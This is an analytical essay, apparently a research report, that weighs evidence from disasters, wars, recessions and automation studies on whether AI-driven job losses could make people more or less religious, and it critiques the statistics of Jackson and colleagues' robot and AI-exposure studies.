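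People can also identify with a religion without believing in God. Someone who watched news footage of the Anglican cathedral's spire falling might have felt Anglican for the first time in years without praying more. The second round of questions also came within a year of the earthquake, when Bentzen's results suggest any effect on conversion would still be visible, so these two rounds can't show whether the 43 stayed religious.

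Older American disasters also brought people into churches. After the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812, church membership rose by 50% within a year in the states they hit, compared with 1% in other states, according to historical figures that Bentzen cites. Membership also grew in counties that the Mississippi flooded in 1927. Americans in those years had almost no public safety net, so they may have joined churches as much for insurance as for comfort.

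### After 11 September 2001

The terror attacks of 11 September 2001 were an almost purely societal shock, because they frightened the whole country but most Americans lost neither a relative nor a job. Church attendance rose briefly. The share of Americans who told the pollster Gallup that they had attended a service in the past week was 41% in May 2001, 47% in the ten days after the attacks and 42% by early November, according to WWRN's *Church attendance back to normal*, a reposted press report. That share had stayed between 39% and 43% for three decades before the attacks, and the increase was no bigger than the usual one at Christmas or Easter.

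The broadcaster Pat Robertson told CNN that the attacks were bringing about one of the greatest spiritual revivals in American history. The share of Americans who told Gallup that religion was gaining influence also rose, from 39% in February to 71% after the attacks, the highest Gallup had ever recorded. That was a rise of 32 points, while attendance rose by 6. Reports that other people are turning to God are therefore probably weak evidence that AI has started a revival.

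Mark Chaves, a sociologist who directs a long-running study of American congregations, told Duke Today that the jump in church attendance after 9/11 lasted just a few weeks (*After 9/11, a short-lived rush to church*, 2016). He said American religion had been declining since at least the 1970s, but so gradually that researchers identified the trend only later. Chaves thinks single events rarely change religious behavior for long, and attributes lasting change to slow shifts such as people marrying later or having no children.

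The best data on how individuals responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 come from Add Health, a large study of young Americans that first interviewed 20,745 adolescents in 1994 and 1995. A new round of interviews ran from July 2001 to May 2002, so researchers could compare young adults who happened to answer before the attacks with those who answered after them. Uecker (2008), in *Religious and spiritual responses to 9/11*, found only modest and short-lived effects on their religious lives.

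Uecker's results by group are harder to explain. As Richard Cimino (2008) reported in *USA: 9/11's spiritual effect found to be short-lived*, religiosity rose most among Catholics, mainline Protestants and young people with no affiliation, and fell among evangelical and black Protestants. Uecker wondered whether the attacks had shaken the faith of the last two groups. Very devout people have little room to become more devout, which could explain why religiosity didn't rise in these groups, but not why it fell. With this many subgroups, some of the pattern could also be due to chance.

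A Pew Research Center survey that winter suggests, by contrast, that the attacks had more effect on people who were already religious. Among highly religious Americans, 21% said they were attending church more because of the attacks, compared with 3% of those who did not consider religion very important. These answers are self-reported, and devout people may be more inclined to say they attend more. The two sources also measured different things. A young Catholic who seldom went to Mass could easily have felt more spiritual that autumn and still not gone.

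In another survey, nine out of ten Americans said they had coped with the attacks by turning to religion. But Molteni points out that religion may help people cope without anyone becoming more religious, since those who already have a faith can draw on it. A woman who already prayed every evening and spent that September praying about New York would be among the nine in ten, but a survey of how often she prays would show no change.

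### COVID-19

The pandemic combined nearly every kind of insecurity. People feared death and lost relatives, and many lost their work. It is a worse experiment than an earthquake, though, because it spread so widely that no unaffected country could serve as a comparison.

The most striking evidence comes from Google searches. In a 2021 study that Molteni reviews, Bentzen used search data from around the world and found that prayer rose by 30%. Citing her work, *Frequency of Private Prayer Predicts Survival Over 6 Years*, a study of chronically ill Americans, reports that searches for the word "prayer" reached their highest level ever recorded in over 90 countries. Search data have an advantage over surveys because they record what people did rather than how they remember or describe it. But they don't show who was searching. Governments had closed places of worship, so some of the increase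 could have come from people who normally prayed with a congregation and looked for prayers online instead.

Around 24% of American adults said their faith had become stronger during the pandemic. In other research, a third of American believers said the outbreak had strengthened theirs. The two figures are consistent if nearly all the strengthening took place among people who already believed. For example, if 72% of adults were believers, a third of them would be 24% of all adults. The surveys used different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the pandemic deepened existing faith and converted few people.

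Measuring people's faith twice is a much better way to detect change than asking them whether it has grown. *Turning toward or away from God*, which surveyed a nationally representative sample early in the pandemic, acknowledges that change is hard to study with a single survey. It cannot tell whether certain kinds of people interpret a crisis in a way that makes them more devout, or whether their religious habits had already made them that kind of person.

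Dutch researchers examined how the pandemic had affected a range of opinions and values, and found that religiosity was the most stable. They concluded that people acquire it young and keep it. Molteni, who doubts that highly secular countries will see religious revivals, notes that the Netherlands is one of the most secular countries in the world, so a large part of the population may have had no religious habit to return to. His own research in Italy suggests the same explanation. During the first wave, Italians with a case of COVID in the family reported praying and attending services more, but only if they had been raised religious.

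Evidence from outside the West is plentiful, but most of it doesn't address whether people became more religious. One review found 20 articles, many on Muslim-majority countries, that associated religious coping and religiosity with lower anxiety, but only a few included any claim about a change in religiosity. Researchers did describe a revival in China, mainly in rural Catholic communities, so this again involved people who already had a religion.

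In Germany, one team found that religiosity rose during the pandemic among people who felt personally insecure, while insecurity about society made no difference. This fits poorly with Norris and Inglehart's expectation that threats to the whole society would matter more, and with the idea that fear of AI could make people religious before it has harmed them. Another German team found that trust in a higher power, prayer and meditation all declined during the second wave and the second lockdown. The danger had not passed by then, so continuing insecurity was not enough to prevent the decline. People may have become used to the danger or been worn out by it.

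Attendance at services since the pandemic is a poor measure of how the pandemic affected belief. During lockdowns, people got out of the habit of going to services and got used to worshipping online, so a church that reopened half empty may have lost people whose faith was as strong as ever. A growing congregation, such as the Epic church in San Francisco, can make belief seem to have risen more than it has. AI upheaval would not close churches, so if people reacted to it as they did to the virus, attendance could reflect more of that reaction than it did in 2020.

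### War

War has had longer-lasting effects on religion than terror attacks or the pandemic. The economist Resul Cesur and two colleagues studied American servicemen after 2001. Senior commanders decide which units go to war, so exposure to combat is close to random among otherwise similar servicemen, and those who saw combat can fairly be compared with those who did not. Combat substantially increased the chance that a man later attended religious services and prayed in private. The effects were largest among enlisted men, those under 25 and the wounded.

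Part of the explanation seems to be that military chaplains were present in the combat zones. This fits the religious-economy view, since frightened young men created demand for religion and the army supplied the clergy. Workers who lose their jobs to AI will not be assigned chaplains, so a similar response would depend on churches and mosques seeking them out.

Civilians show a similar pattern. Villagers hit hard by civil war were more likely to belong to a religious group than those hit less hard, by 12 percentage points in Sierra Leone, 14 in Uganda and 41 in Tajikistan. They were interviewed between five and thirteen years after the fighting. The association also appeared among neighbors in the same village, and it was more consistent for religious groups than for groups such as sports teams and savings clubs. However, no one had asked these villagers about religion before the war, so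 they may already have differed.

America's experience of the Second World War was milder but also lasted for years. A year after the attack on Pearl Harbor, growing numbers of Americans, especially young adults, told Gallup that they were reading the Bible more intently. Gallup describes the piety of the 1940s as carrying over into the religious revival of the 1950s, though it calls the survey data on such events sketchy. The 1950s were also a time of prosperity and large families, so the war may explain only part of the revival.

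### What the shocks have in common

Most of the people who responded to these shocks seem to have been religious already. The American and Italian evidence from the pandemic supports this, as does Bentzen's finding that earthquakes had no significant effect on belief in God or in life after death, although she could test this in only half as many districts. The clearest exceptions are Christchurch and the young Americans with no religious affiliation in 2001. Both are reasons to expect some conversion after a shock, but the Christchurch effect amounts to a few dozen people and the American one faded quickly.

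The response was also largely private. People prayed, searched for prayers, or told an interviewer that God mattered more to them. Attendance at religious services rose for a few weeks after the 2001 terror attacks. It rose for much longer among people who had been through a war, who had suffered far more than most people near an earthquake.

The rise in religiosity was usually temporary, except after war, and how long it lasted depended on the measure. Attendance at religious services returned to normal less than two months after the September 11 attacks, whereas the importance people gave to God stayed higher for up to a decade after an earthquake. An effect that lasts a decade could matter politically because two or three elections could take place in that time.

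AI upheaval might come as a series of shocks, with one profession after another losing its work. It would then matter less that each shock's effect on religiosity fades, because the next shock would arrive before the effect had worn off. Bentzen's results only partly support this idea. People in earthquake-prone districts are more religious than others in their country, perhaps because repeated danger has made them so, but one more earthquake changes their religiosity little. Similarly, by the fifth round of layoffs, people might be somewhat more religious than before the first but no longer react much to the news.

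## Religion in recessions and after job loss

The AI upheaval that Siegman and others describe would mainly take away people's work and income, so economic crises are a closer guide to it than earthquakes and epidemics, which threaten people's lives. Some studies of economic crises find that hardship drew people into mosques and churches, but those that follow individual Europeans through a fall in income find almost no change.

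### Koran study in the Indonesian crisis

The best evidence for an effect comes from Indonesia. Between 1997 and 1998, the rupiah fell from 2,400 per US dollar to 16,000, and food prices rose by about 160%. In *Club Goods and Group Identity*, the economist Daniel Chen (2008) used a government survey that had begun following households in 100 villages before the crisis. In August 1998, just after the worst of it, 8,140 of these households were asked whether they had done more or less communal Koran study in the past three months. At these sessions, villagers, often 50 to 80 at a time, read the Koran together in Arabic, listen to a talk and give money to the mosque.

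Chen measured distress by the fall in each household's monthly non-food spending per person. He left out food because farmers could eat their own crops. Spending fell by an average of $4.70, from about $7.30 before the crisis, though the collapse of the rupiah probably makes the loss look bigger in dollars than it was for the villagers.

Households whose spending fell further were not noticeably more likely to take up Koran study. That comparison could mislead, because households that turned to their Koran group might have received help that kept their spending from falling as far. Chen therefore looked for people whom the crisis hit more or less hard for reasons unrelated to their faith. Rice farmers did relatively well because the price of rice soared. Government employees did badly because the law fixed their salaries while prices rose. He also checked two similar groups without this particular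 advantage or disadvantage, service workers and owners of dry land, which does not grow rice.

| Household | Fall in monthly nonfood spending, compared with others | Koran study, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Head works for the government | $2.04 larger | 6 points more likely to increase |
| Each hectare of rice land | $1.13 smaller | 2 points more likely to decrease |
| Head works in services | No clear difference | Almost no difference |
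| Each hectare of dry land | $0.39 smaller | Almost no difference |

He estimates from the first two rows that each dollar of lost spending made a household about 2 percentage points more likely to increase its Koran study. At that rate, the average loss would have made a household about 9 points more likely to do so.

Most of the government employees in the villages worked in schools or health care, and they were better educated than their neighbors. They kept their jobs, but their pay bought much less, which could also happen to office workers if AI holds down their wages.

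But these estimates measure gaps between households, and part of the gap arose because rice farmers studied the Koran less. If AI enriches some people while it impoverishes others, the winners might also become less religious, offsetting some of the rise among the losers. Participation across the whole sample did grow, from 61% of households in August 1998 to 71% a year later, but nobody had asked the question before the crisis, so the total effect is unknown.

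Households were also about 1 percentage point more likely to move a child to an Islamic school for each dollar of spending they lost. This is surprising, because those schools charged more than secular ones and their pupils went on to gain less from their education. The estimate is less certain than the one for Koran study, but the change in schooling may matter more in the long run if insecurity makes people religious mainly through their upbringing.

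### Why Koran groups and not sports clubs

Spare time and a wish for company do not seem to explain why people turned to Koran study. Either motive should have led them to join other things as well, but the survey found that distress had little or no effect on participation in sports, burial societies, clubs that taught practical skills, women's welfare groups or rotating savings clubs, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns to draw on it. The affected households also had no more free time than others, since they worked slightly longer hours.

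Chen also found that families did not do more Koran study after an infant died. He concludes that people were seeking material help rather than consolation. Infant deaths are a fair test of whether grieving people turn to study groups, but the survey had no comparable question about changes in private prayer, where religious coping should appear first.

His alternative is that Koran groups work as insurance. Their benefits are what economists call a club good, which members share and outsiders do not. In his model, each household gives part of its income to a common pool, and the group divides the pool according to the percentage of income each household gave, not the amount. A poor family and a rich family that each give a tenth of their income count as equally devout.

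Take a group of two households, a rice farmer who earns 100 this month and a teacher whose pay is now worth 40.

| What they give | Farmer ends with | Teacher ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gives anything | 100 | 40 |
| Both give 10% | 97 | 43 |
| Farmer gives 10%, teacher 20% | 96 | 44 |
| Farmer gives 5%, teacher 20% | 97.6 | 42.4 |

The teacher gains by becoming more devout only if the farmer stays and contributes, but the farmer gains by becoming less devout. Chen thinks social pressure keeps the farmer in. Indonesians told him that they attended partly to avoid being shamed by their neighbors. Savings clubs lack such pressure, and during the crisis more people cut back on them than took them up.

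The pool also needs members, such as a farmer, whose incomes hold up when other members' incomes fall. If both households earned 40 and gave 10%, each would get back exactly what it had put in. A congregation of accountants who all lost their jobs to the same software would have this problem.

There is some direct evidence that this insurance helped the households that took part. Among households that had increased their Koran study, the likelihood of needing alms or credit for basic needs had fallen by half three months later, compared with 20% among households that had cut back and 5% among those that had never taken part. The survey did not record who gave what to whom, but one group in Chen's interviews matched job seekers with employers by public announcement, and a woman in another received a new bed after a fire.

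Where villagers could borrow from a bank or a microfinance lender, the effect of distress on Koran study was about 80% smaller, even after he allowed for how urban and commercially developed a village was. If this carries over to rich countries, where most people have a bank account and the state pays unemployment benefit, AI layoffs should send far fewer people to a congregation for help. But a loan is most useful to someone who expects to earn again, so it suits a teacher waiting for her salary to catch up with prices better than a translator whose profession has disappeared.

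### Church membership after the 1927 flood

The Mississippi flood of 1927 drowned 246 people and caused vast economic losses. It damaged the property of nearly a million people in a region where hardly anyone had flood insurance. In *Religion as Social Insurance*, Ager, Hansen and colleagues (2024) compared flooded and unflooded counties in the seven affected states, using church censuses from 1926 and 1936. They estimate that the flood raised church membership by 14.5 percentage points, from 36.1% of the population. Before the flood, membership had followed similar trends in both groups of counties.

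Two-thirds of the increase went to conservative churches. A strict church asks for time, money and obedience, and it may shun people who leave. In the economist Laurence Iannaccone's version of the club-goods argument, these demands discourage people who would take help without giving any. The remaining members are more willing and able to help, which appeals to a family that has just lost its house and livestock.

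As in Indonesia, credit weakened the effect. Membership rose less in counties with local banks or more financial wealth. *Church Membership and Social Insurance* (Ager, Hansen and Lønstrup, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also found a stronger effect where economic losses were severe.

Many Southern Baptist and Southern Methodist congregations refused to take part in the 1936 church census. The result holds when Ager and colleagues exclude both denominations, and Baptist records from the Mississippi Delta show the same surge of new members year by year.

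Ager and colleagues found no sign that the new members became more devout. They use religious names for children as a measure of belief, though a crude one, and parents in flooded areas were no more likely than before to choose such names. Bentzen found the reverse pattern after earthquakes, when belief rose with no clear change in attendance. The two results are compatible because her study left out the districts that had suffered the damage. People may pray when they hear of a disaster nearby, but also need a congregation when they lose their property.

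Membership was still higher in the flooded counties in 1980 and 1990, long after anyone needed help with flood damage. A strict church makes it hard to leave, and members bring up their children in it. If AI upheaval led people to join congregations for practical reasons, the political effects could therefore last much longer than a brief increase in prayer would.

Other research shows that congregations protect their members. Rajeev Dehejia, Thomas DeLeire and Erzo Luttmer found in survey data that people who had been giving a larger share of their income to religious organizations suffered smaller drops in spending and happiness when their incomes fell. This doesn't show that anyone joins a congregation because of a loss. Emmanuelle Auriol and colleagues came closer to testing people's motives with an experiment in a Pentecostal church in Ghana. They studied how members divided money between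 their church, a secular charity and a national prayer event, and concluded that formal insurance could partly replace the protection members sought through religious giving.

### American churches and the business cycle

The United States has had banks and unemployment benefits for decades, so its recessions are a better guide to what AI might do in a rich country. In *Business Cycle and Religiosity* (2007), the economist David Beckworth used data on about 25 denominations from 1968 to 2004. He found that evangelical Protestant churches grew faster in bad times, while mainline churches, the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations, mostly did better in good times.

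The growth rate of evangelical membership jumped by 50% in each recession. *The Economist* mistakenly reported that membership itself had jumped by 50%, an error Beckworth (2009) pointed out in *Economist Magazine on Church Attendance*. If a denomination of 100,000 members normally grew by 2% a year, it would gain 3,000 people in a recession year instead of 2,000. The extra 1,000 would be 1% of its membership, too few to call a national revival. Membership totals also don't show whether those 1,000 had been unbelievers, lapsed evangelicals or Methodists.

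Beckworth thinks evangelical churches offer more certainty than mainline ones, and a God who can get a person a job. He also thinks their members tend to earn less, so they give up less by spending time at church when work is scarce. This second explanation does not depend on people using religion to cope or as insurance. It would apply to anyone AI left with more free time on weekdays, but it does not fit the Indonesian households that studied the Koran more even while working longer hours.

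Critics pointed out that people can attend a church for decades without joining, and that membership drops when a group of congregations breaks away. Beckworth replied that such events would not produce a pattern that followed the economy for more than 30 years and appeared only among evangelicals. He attributes about a third of the variation in evangelical growth to the economy.

In December 2008, a front-page story in *The New York Times* used his unpublished paper to support reports of crowded evangelical churches, according to Christianity Today's *Recession and Religiosity Redux* (2009). But Gallup's *Despite Recession, No Uptick in Americans’ Religiosity* (2009), which analyzed 428,516 interviews from January 2008 to March 2009, found no increase. Throughout that period, about 42% of Americans said they attended church weekly or almost weekly, and about 65% said religion was important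 in their daily lives. *Is a Bad Economy Good for Church Attendance?* (Liu, 2009) also found no increase in weekly attendance in Pew's surveys, even though by February 2009 the stock market had lost more than half its value since October 2007.

Beckworth reasonably objected that a national average is a poor test, because most people keep their jobs in a recession. Suppose unemployment rises by 5 percentage points, and losing a job makes a person 10 points more likely to attend services every week. National attendance would then rise by half a point, too little to stand out in a monthly poll with a margin of error of one point. In a Pew survey from November 2001, he found that unemployed evangelicals were more likely than other evangelicals to attend weekly, even after he allowed for the effect of the September 11 attacks. But that survey compared different people at one time, so it can't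 show that losing a job changed anyone's attendance.

The 2009 figures by income offer him a little support. Weekly attendance among people earning under $30,000 rose from 37% in 2007 to 42% in 2009, while it moved by only a point in the higher brackets, according to Baptist Standard's *Financial downturn hasn’t sparked overall boost in church attendance*. But a Pew researcher quoted there described attendance as steady in every bracket, and two surveys are weak evidence.

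The polls are much better evidence about people who were frightened but still employed. Between September and December 2008, Americans became far gloomier about the economy, but the share who said religion was important to them did not rise. This counts against the idea that a societal threat can make people more religious before it affects them personally. Fear of AI might be different because it involves questions about human purpose, but the financial crisis was a serious threat to a fairly religious country, and neither of Gallup's measures changed. Religious Americans may have prayed more, which neither question would have detected.

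Religion may still have helped them. Baylor University's *Religious Affiliation Protects People’s Well-Being During Distressful Times, Study Finds* (2020) reports that, in polls from 2008 to 2017, religious Americans' well-being held up better in the recession than other people's.

### The same people before and after a loss

Unemployed and poorer Europeans are somewhat more religious than others on average, but something in their background could explain both their hardship and their religiosity. Panel studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people year after year. Molteni knew of only two panel studies of how religiosity responds to misfortune, his own and one by Ingrid Storm.

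Using the British Household Panel Survey, Storm found that people became less religious when their household's income rose, but not more religious when it fell. Molteni, who also used German data, found that a partner's death had the small effect mentioned earlier and that other misfortunes had none. He thinks a temporary job loss or a drop in income matters only in particular circumstances, because it seldom threatens anyone's life.

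Of all the studies in the literature, these come closest to measuring what happens to a person whose job disappears. Their results count against premise 2 but don't settle it. Britain and Germany have public health care and unemployment benefit, and many people there have no congregation to return to, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Panel studies of this kind are also poor at detecting effects that reach a whole country at once. If mass layoffs changed how everyone in a town lived, a worker who lost her job and a neighbor who kept his might both become more religious, and comparing them would show no difference.

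Buser (2014), in *The Effect of Income on Religiousness*, tested this in Ecuador, a poorer and more religious country. Ecuador's government pays a monthly cash transfer to the poorest 40% of households, ranked by a wealth index. When it updated the index in 2009, some families just above or below the line gained or lost $35 a month, about 12% of the group's average spending. Families could not know where the line would fall, so those on either side were otherwise much alike. Buser surveyed 2,645 of these households about two years later.

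Families who gained the money went to church about three more times a month than similar families who never received it, while families who lost it went as often as those who kept it. Neither group rated itself as more or less religious than its comparison group. Buser's explanation is that churchgoing takes time and money, and a family with a little extra can afford to take part and be seen to give. Evangelical churches traditionally expect a tenth of a member's income. Families who gained the money also seem to have moved toward evangelical churches, and those who lost it back to the Catholic Church, but this result depends on how he analyzes the data.

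Storm and Buser disagree about the effect of extra income, perhaps because Storm measured religiosity in Britain and Buser measured churchgoing in poor Ecuadorian neighborhoods. But they agree that losing income did not make people more religious, which is the more relevant finding here because the argument about AI concerns people who lose income.

None of this research follows workers who lost their jobs to a machine, a foreign factory or a plant closure. In 2019, the economists Costa, Junior and Rocha found that a negative economic shock in Brazil had divergent effects on religious activity, which suggests that different kinds of religion may respond differently.

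### Egyptian graduates

An AI boom might leave many young people with enough to live on but no prospect of the career they trained for. The closest precedent is Egypt, where young people got more education than their parents but not the careers they expected it to bring. The economists Christine Binzel and Jean-Paul Carvalho connect this decline in social mobility to the country's Islamic revival. Bentzen notes that they interpret religion here as a way of coping psychologically rather than a source of material aid.

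Their argument has different policy implications from Chen's. If graduates turn to religion because their hopes have failed, neither a bank loan nor a basic income will do much to stop them, since neither provides the career they hoped for. Their argument is also the closest in this section to Siegman's forecast, because the graduates had lost a future they felt they had earned. It concerns young people, whose religious habits are still forming.

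The Egyptian case is harder to interpret than the Indonesian one, because a revival that coincides with blocked careers in one country could have other causes, including the hospitals and schools that the Muslim Brotherhood ran. Egyptian graduates had also grown up in a society where nearly everyone was religious, so adopting a more demanding form of Islam was a small change for them. It would be a much larger change for a disappointed graduate in secular Stockholm, who might turn to politics or computer games first.

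### When hardship fills congregations

Thin public support is the most obvious difference between the places where hardship raised religious participation and those where it did not. Indonesian villagers and Mississippi farmers had few other sources of help, and in both cases the effect was smaller where people could borrow. Britons and Germans, whose participation did not rise, had welfare states. But poor Ecuadorians also had few other sources of help, and losing the transfer did not make them attend church more. Their loss was much smaller, so it seems that a family must lose more than it can absorb before a congregation's help is worth what belonging demands.

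Strong congregations also seem to matter, since conservative churches gained most after the flood and evangelical ones gained most in recessions. But in Indonesia, participation in Koran study rose more in places without a mosque or Islamic chapel (from 47% to 73%) than elsewhere (from 64% to 71%). A study group can meet in someone's house, so a willing leader may matter more than a building. Alternatively, the places that started lower may have had more room to grow.

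It is hard to separate the effects of a weak safety net or blocked expectations from how religious people already were. In Chen's villages, 85% of households worshipped and 75% owned a Koran. No study here covers a secular country with a weak safety net. The United States in 2008 was fairly religious and had a weaker safety net than most of Europe, but it showed no overall rise in religiosity. Blocked expectations might make people more religious even where the safety net is generous, but only the Egyptian case suggests this.

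Losses from AI could also last longer than those in any of these crises. A mosque or church can support a family through a bad year because the family will later help someone else. Chen found that Indonesian villages with more religious institutions spread the shock of the crisis more evenly but were no more equal in the long run. A worker whose skills AI has made permanently worthless would need help more than an Indonesian teacher did, and the other members would have less reason to keep paying for it.

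## Evidence that automation weakens religion

AI upheaval might drive people toward religion while the technology behind it drives them away. Premise 3, that nothing else about AI cancels the rise, would then be false. The main evidence that automation weakens religion is *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, in which Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam, Pok Man Tang, Chris Sibley and Adam Waytz report five studies with more than three million participants in total. No independent team seems to have repeated any of the studies by late 2026, so the case depends almost entirely on the original data.

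### Gods, machines and practical problems

Many people ask gods for practical help. Shamans use divination to forecast the weather or choose a cure, and Christians pray more when they fall ill or run short of money. Jackson and colleagues call this the instrumental value of religion, distinct from the moral guidance and sense of purpose it also provides. They argue that people who can get forecasts, diagnoses and answers from a machine have less reason to ask for supernatural help. Such people pray less and take part in fewer rituals, which may gradually weaken their belief. Their children and friends also see fewer displays of faith, and people acquire a religion partly by watching devout people act on it.

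Religion survived the industrial revolution, and believers tend to regard science as compatible with their faith. Jackson's team think automation affects religion differently from science and ordinary machinery because people credit automation with almost supernatural powers. They cite research in which people associated robots and AI more with gods than with humans.

Insecurity theory also predicts that technology will make people less religious, but only by making their lives safer. Jackson's team argues that the effect depends on whether people believe machines can solve their problems. Safety and faith in machines have usually grown together, but AI upheaval could make people less safe while increasing their faith in machines. If a bookkeeper loses her job to software, her life is less secure, so insecurity theory predicts that she will become more religious, if she changes at all. But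 she has also watched a machine do in seconds what used to take her a week, which might make her less religious.

### Robots in countries and cities

Jackson and colleagues compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, using yearly counts of industrial robots and Gallup interviews with about two million people. Gallup asked whether religion was an important part of people's daily lives. In countries with many robots (one standard deviation above average, or roughly the top sixth), religiosity fell by about 3% per decade. In countries with few robots, it rose by an estimated 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

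These estimates control for income, population, mobile phones, access to electricity and attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion. The team had data on those attitudes for only 49 of the 68 countries, so the 3% estimate is based on those 49. The attitudes predicted how religious a country was but not how fast its religiosity fell, which fits poorly with Inglehart's claim that a change in such attitudes caused the recent decline.

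Jackson's team compared countries with many robots to countries with few. They showed that religion declined faster in the first group, but not that it declined after the robots arrived. Something else that countries with many robots, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, have in common could explain the faster decline. An obvious candidate is the expansion of higher education, which was the best predictor in van Ingen and Moor's study and which Jackson's team did not control for.

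The number of robots used in mining alone, or in farming alone, predicted religious decline about as well as the total number of robots did. The paper treats this as a sign that the result is robust. But few people see a mining robot, so the counts may be a proxy for something broader about advanced industrial economies.

Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences. The team compared 110 American metropolitan areas, using Gallup interviews with more than a million people from 2008 to 2016 and the growth in robots between 2010 and 2015. That growth ranged from under 2% in Shreveport, Louisiana, to 33.5% in Charleston, West Virginia. Areas with fast robot growth were no less religious than others on average, but religion lost importance there at about 3% per decade, while it did not decline in areas with slow growth.

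Some of those robots may have replaced factory workers, so this study could be the most informative one about AI layoffs. The researchers adjusted for each area's unemployment rate, but their model failed when they also tried to let unemployment affect the trend in religion. They therefore could not tell whether religion declined because people worked alongside robots or because people lost work to them. If job losses were the cause, the result would be evidence against premise 2 but would have little bearing on premise 3.

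The team also used monthly Google searches from 2011 to 2020 to see whether changes in searches for AI came before or after changes in searches for prayer. More searches for AI and coding predicted fewer searches for "prayer" ten months later, but more searches for "prayer" also predicted fewer for AI seven months later. Those were the only significant results in 24 tests, covering 12 delays in each direction, and chance alone would produce about one. The team calls this analysis highly exploratory, which seems right.

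### Programmers in New Zealand

The best data on individuals come from the same New Zealand national survey that recorded religious change after the Christchurch earthquake. Between 2009 and 2020, 69,021 people took part at least once, and 46,680 reported their religion more than once. Because the survey did not ask whether people worked with AI, Jackson and colleagues measured "AI exposure" by matching each person's job to an American database that rates how important programming is in each occupation. A web developer in 2012 would have scored high even if they had never used AI.

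The best-known result is an odds ratio of 0.55 for belief in God. This means that the odds of believing, or the number of believers for every non-believer, were 45% lower for people whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. If someone in an average job has a 50% chance of believing, someone with that higher exposure has a 35% chance, a drop of less than a third. The original paper and Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* both wrongly describe the more exposed group as 45% less likely to believe.

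This estimate mixes differences between people with changes in the same person, and programmers may have been less religious before they wrote any code. The team therefore ran a second model on 5,542 people who had taken part at least six times. It separated the effect of having a job more exposed than other people's from the effect of being more exposed than one's own average.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | An even chance of believing becomes |
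|---|---|---|
| First model, both effects mixed | 0.55 | 35% |
| Second model, different people | 0.93 | 48% |
| Second model, same person over time | 0.98 | 49.5% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to premise 3 because it concerns people whose jobs changed. By this estimate, moving into a job with much more programming lowers a person's chance of believing in God by half a percentage point. The effect is statistically significant but hardly matters in practice.

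However, the second model's units are uncertain. Jackson's team do not say that it measured exposure in standard deviations, as the first did, and the gap between 0.55 and 0.93 is suspiciously large. The smaller sample doesn't explain the gap, because the first model gave similar results when the team limited it to people who had taken part six times. If the second model used single points on the database's 100-point scale, a move of 20 points toward programming would lower a 50% chance of belief to about 40%, a substantial effect. The team have published their data, so another researcher could check which units the model used.

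Even the larger effect could not explain much of New Zealand's religious decline. The share of participants who believed in God fell from 61% to 41% between the survey's second and last rounds, while their average programming score rose only from about 13 to 15 out of 100.

People in medical jobs were more likely than others to believe in God. That is odd if people become less religious when they can solve practical problems by other means, since illness is one of the main things people pray about. But nurses and doctors also see a lot of death, which may make them more religious, and religious people may be drawn to caring work.

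In a supplementary study, participants thought that AI jobs dealt more with how things work than with why, and that such tasks were less likely to inspire devotion. If this explains the New Zealand result, AI would mainly affect the faith of the people who build it, and would have less effect on the much larger number who use it or lose work to it.

### A factory and two experiments

In Indonesia, Jackson and colleagues followed 238 employees of a food manufacturer, most of them Muslim, for three weeks while their plant introduced AI. Workers who used AI more in the first week were less religious in the second, with a correlation of −0.24. AI use was more strongly linked to how much God, prayer and their religious community mattered to them than to how often they prayed, read scripture or attended services. The link remained statistically significant, though only just, after the team adjusted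 for how religious the workers were in the first week.

That adjustment does less than it seems to, because the team asked different questions about religion each week. Workers' answers in the first week barely predicted their answers in the second, although few people's faith can have changed much in seven days. The earlier questions must have missed most of the lasting differences between workers, so the less religious workers may simply have been quicker to try AI.

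A randomized experiment avoids this problem. About 1,400 people each read three short passages. Half read about AI, including a description of ChatGPT, and half read about other science, such as how grasses form the pores they breathe through. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether each passage strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Ratings were 0.43 points lower for the AI passages, and 0.71 points lower after the team adjusted for how impressive and technically sophisticated people found the passages. Among religious participants, the gap was 1.05 points.

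A low rating means only that a passage failed to strengthen someone's faith. A Christian who reads about how grass breathes may feel closer to God because she sees plants as part of creation, and there is little reason to expect a description of ChatGPT to do the same. No group read a neutral passage, so the AI passages may have had no effect while the science passages raised people's ratings.

The team ran a smaller experiment at a day-long seminar on AI for 76 business executives, half of whom answered questions before it and half after it. Those who answered afterwards were more inclined to think that AI lets humans "break" the laws of nature. On average, the two groups gave similar ratings to the importance of God, prayer and religious services in the workplace. Among very religious executives, those who answered afterwards rated prayer and services as less important, but not belief in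 God. This fits the instrumental mechanism, since people ask for help through prayer, but the evidence comes from a handful of executives and only from questions about work.

### People who gain from automation and people who lose

These results mostly describe people whom automation helped or at least didn't harm, whereas the argument for a religious revival is about people it hurts. Almost nobody in this research is known to have lost anything to automation. The programmers in New Zealand had skills that employers wanted, the Indonesian workers still had their jobs, and the countries with the most robots include some of the richest in the world.

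The instrumental mechanism may not apply to people who lose their jobs to automation. A farmer whose sprinklers adjust to the weather has less reason to pray for rain, but a bookkeeper replaced by software now needs a new job, which is the kind of thing people pray for. AI can write her application, but it can't make anyone hire her. If AI enriches one region and ruins another, religion could weaken in the first and hold steady or grow in the second, which would be consistent with both theories.

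The figures for countries, cities and New Zealand also all end by 2020, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Current AI can diagnose an illness or answer a question about death, which industrial robots cannot do, so if the hypothesis is correct, the effect might be much larger now. Jackson's team expect people to be less impressed by machines that resemble ordinary factory equipment, so industrial robots are a strange choice for testing their idea, and weak results for robots don't rule out strong ones for chatbots.

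They acknowledge that religion might endure as a source of moral guidance, because people generally dislike letting machines make moral decisions. This attitude may be changing. Zheng (2026) reports in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that religious Americans are particularly open to asking AI for moral advice.

### Chatbots in place of clergy

A chatbot competes with religion much more directly than a robot does, because it can talk about a layoff or a death at any hour. In February 2026, 1 in 10 American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, far fewer than the 42% who used them to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, 1 in 5 said they used chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Young adults have the least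 settled religious habits, so the effect on religion could be larger than the overall figure suggests.

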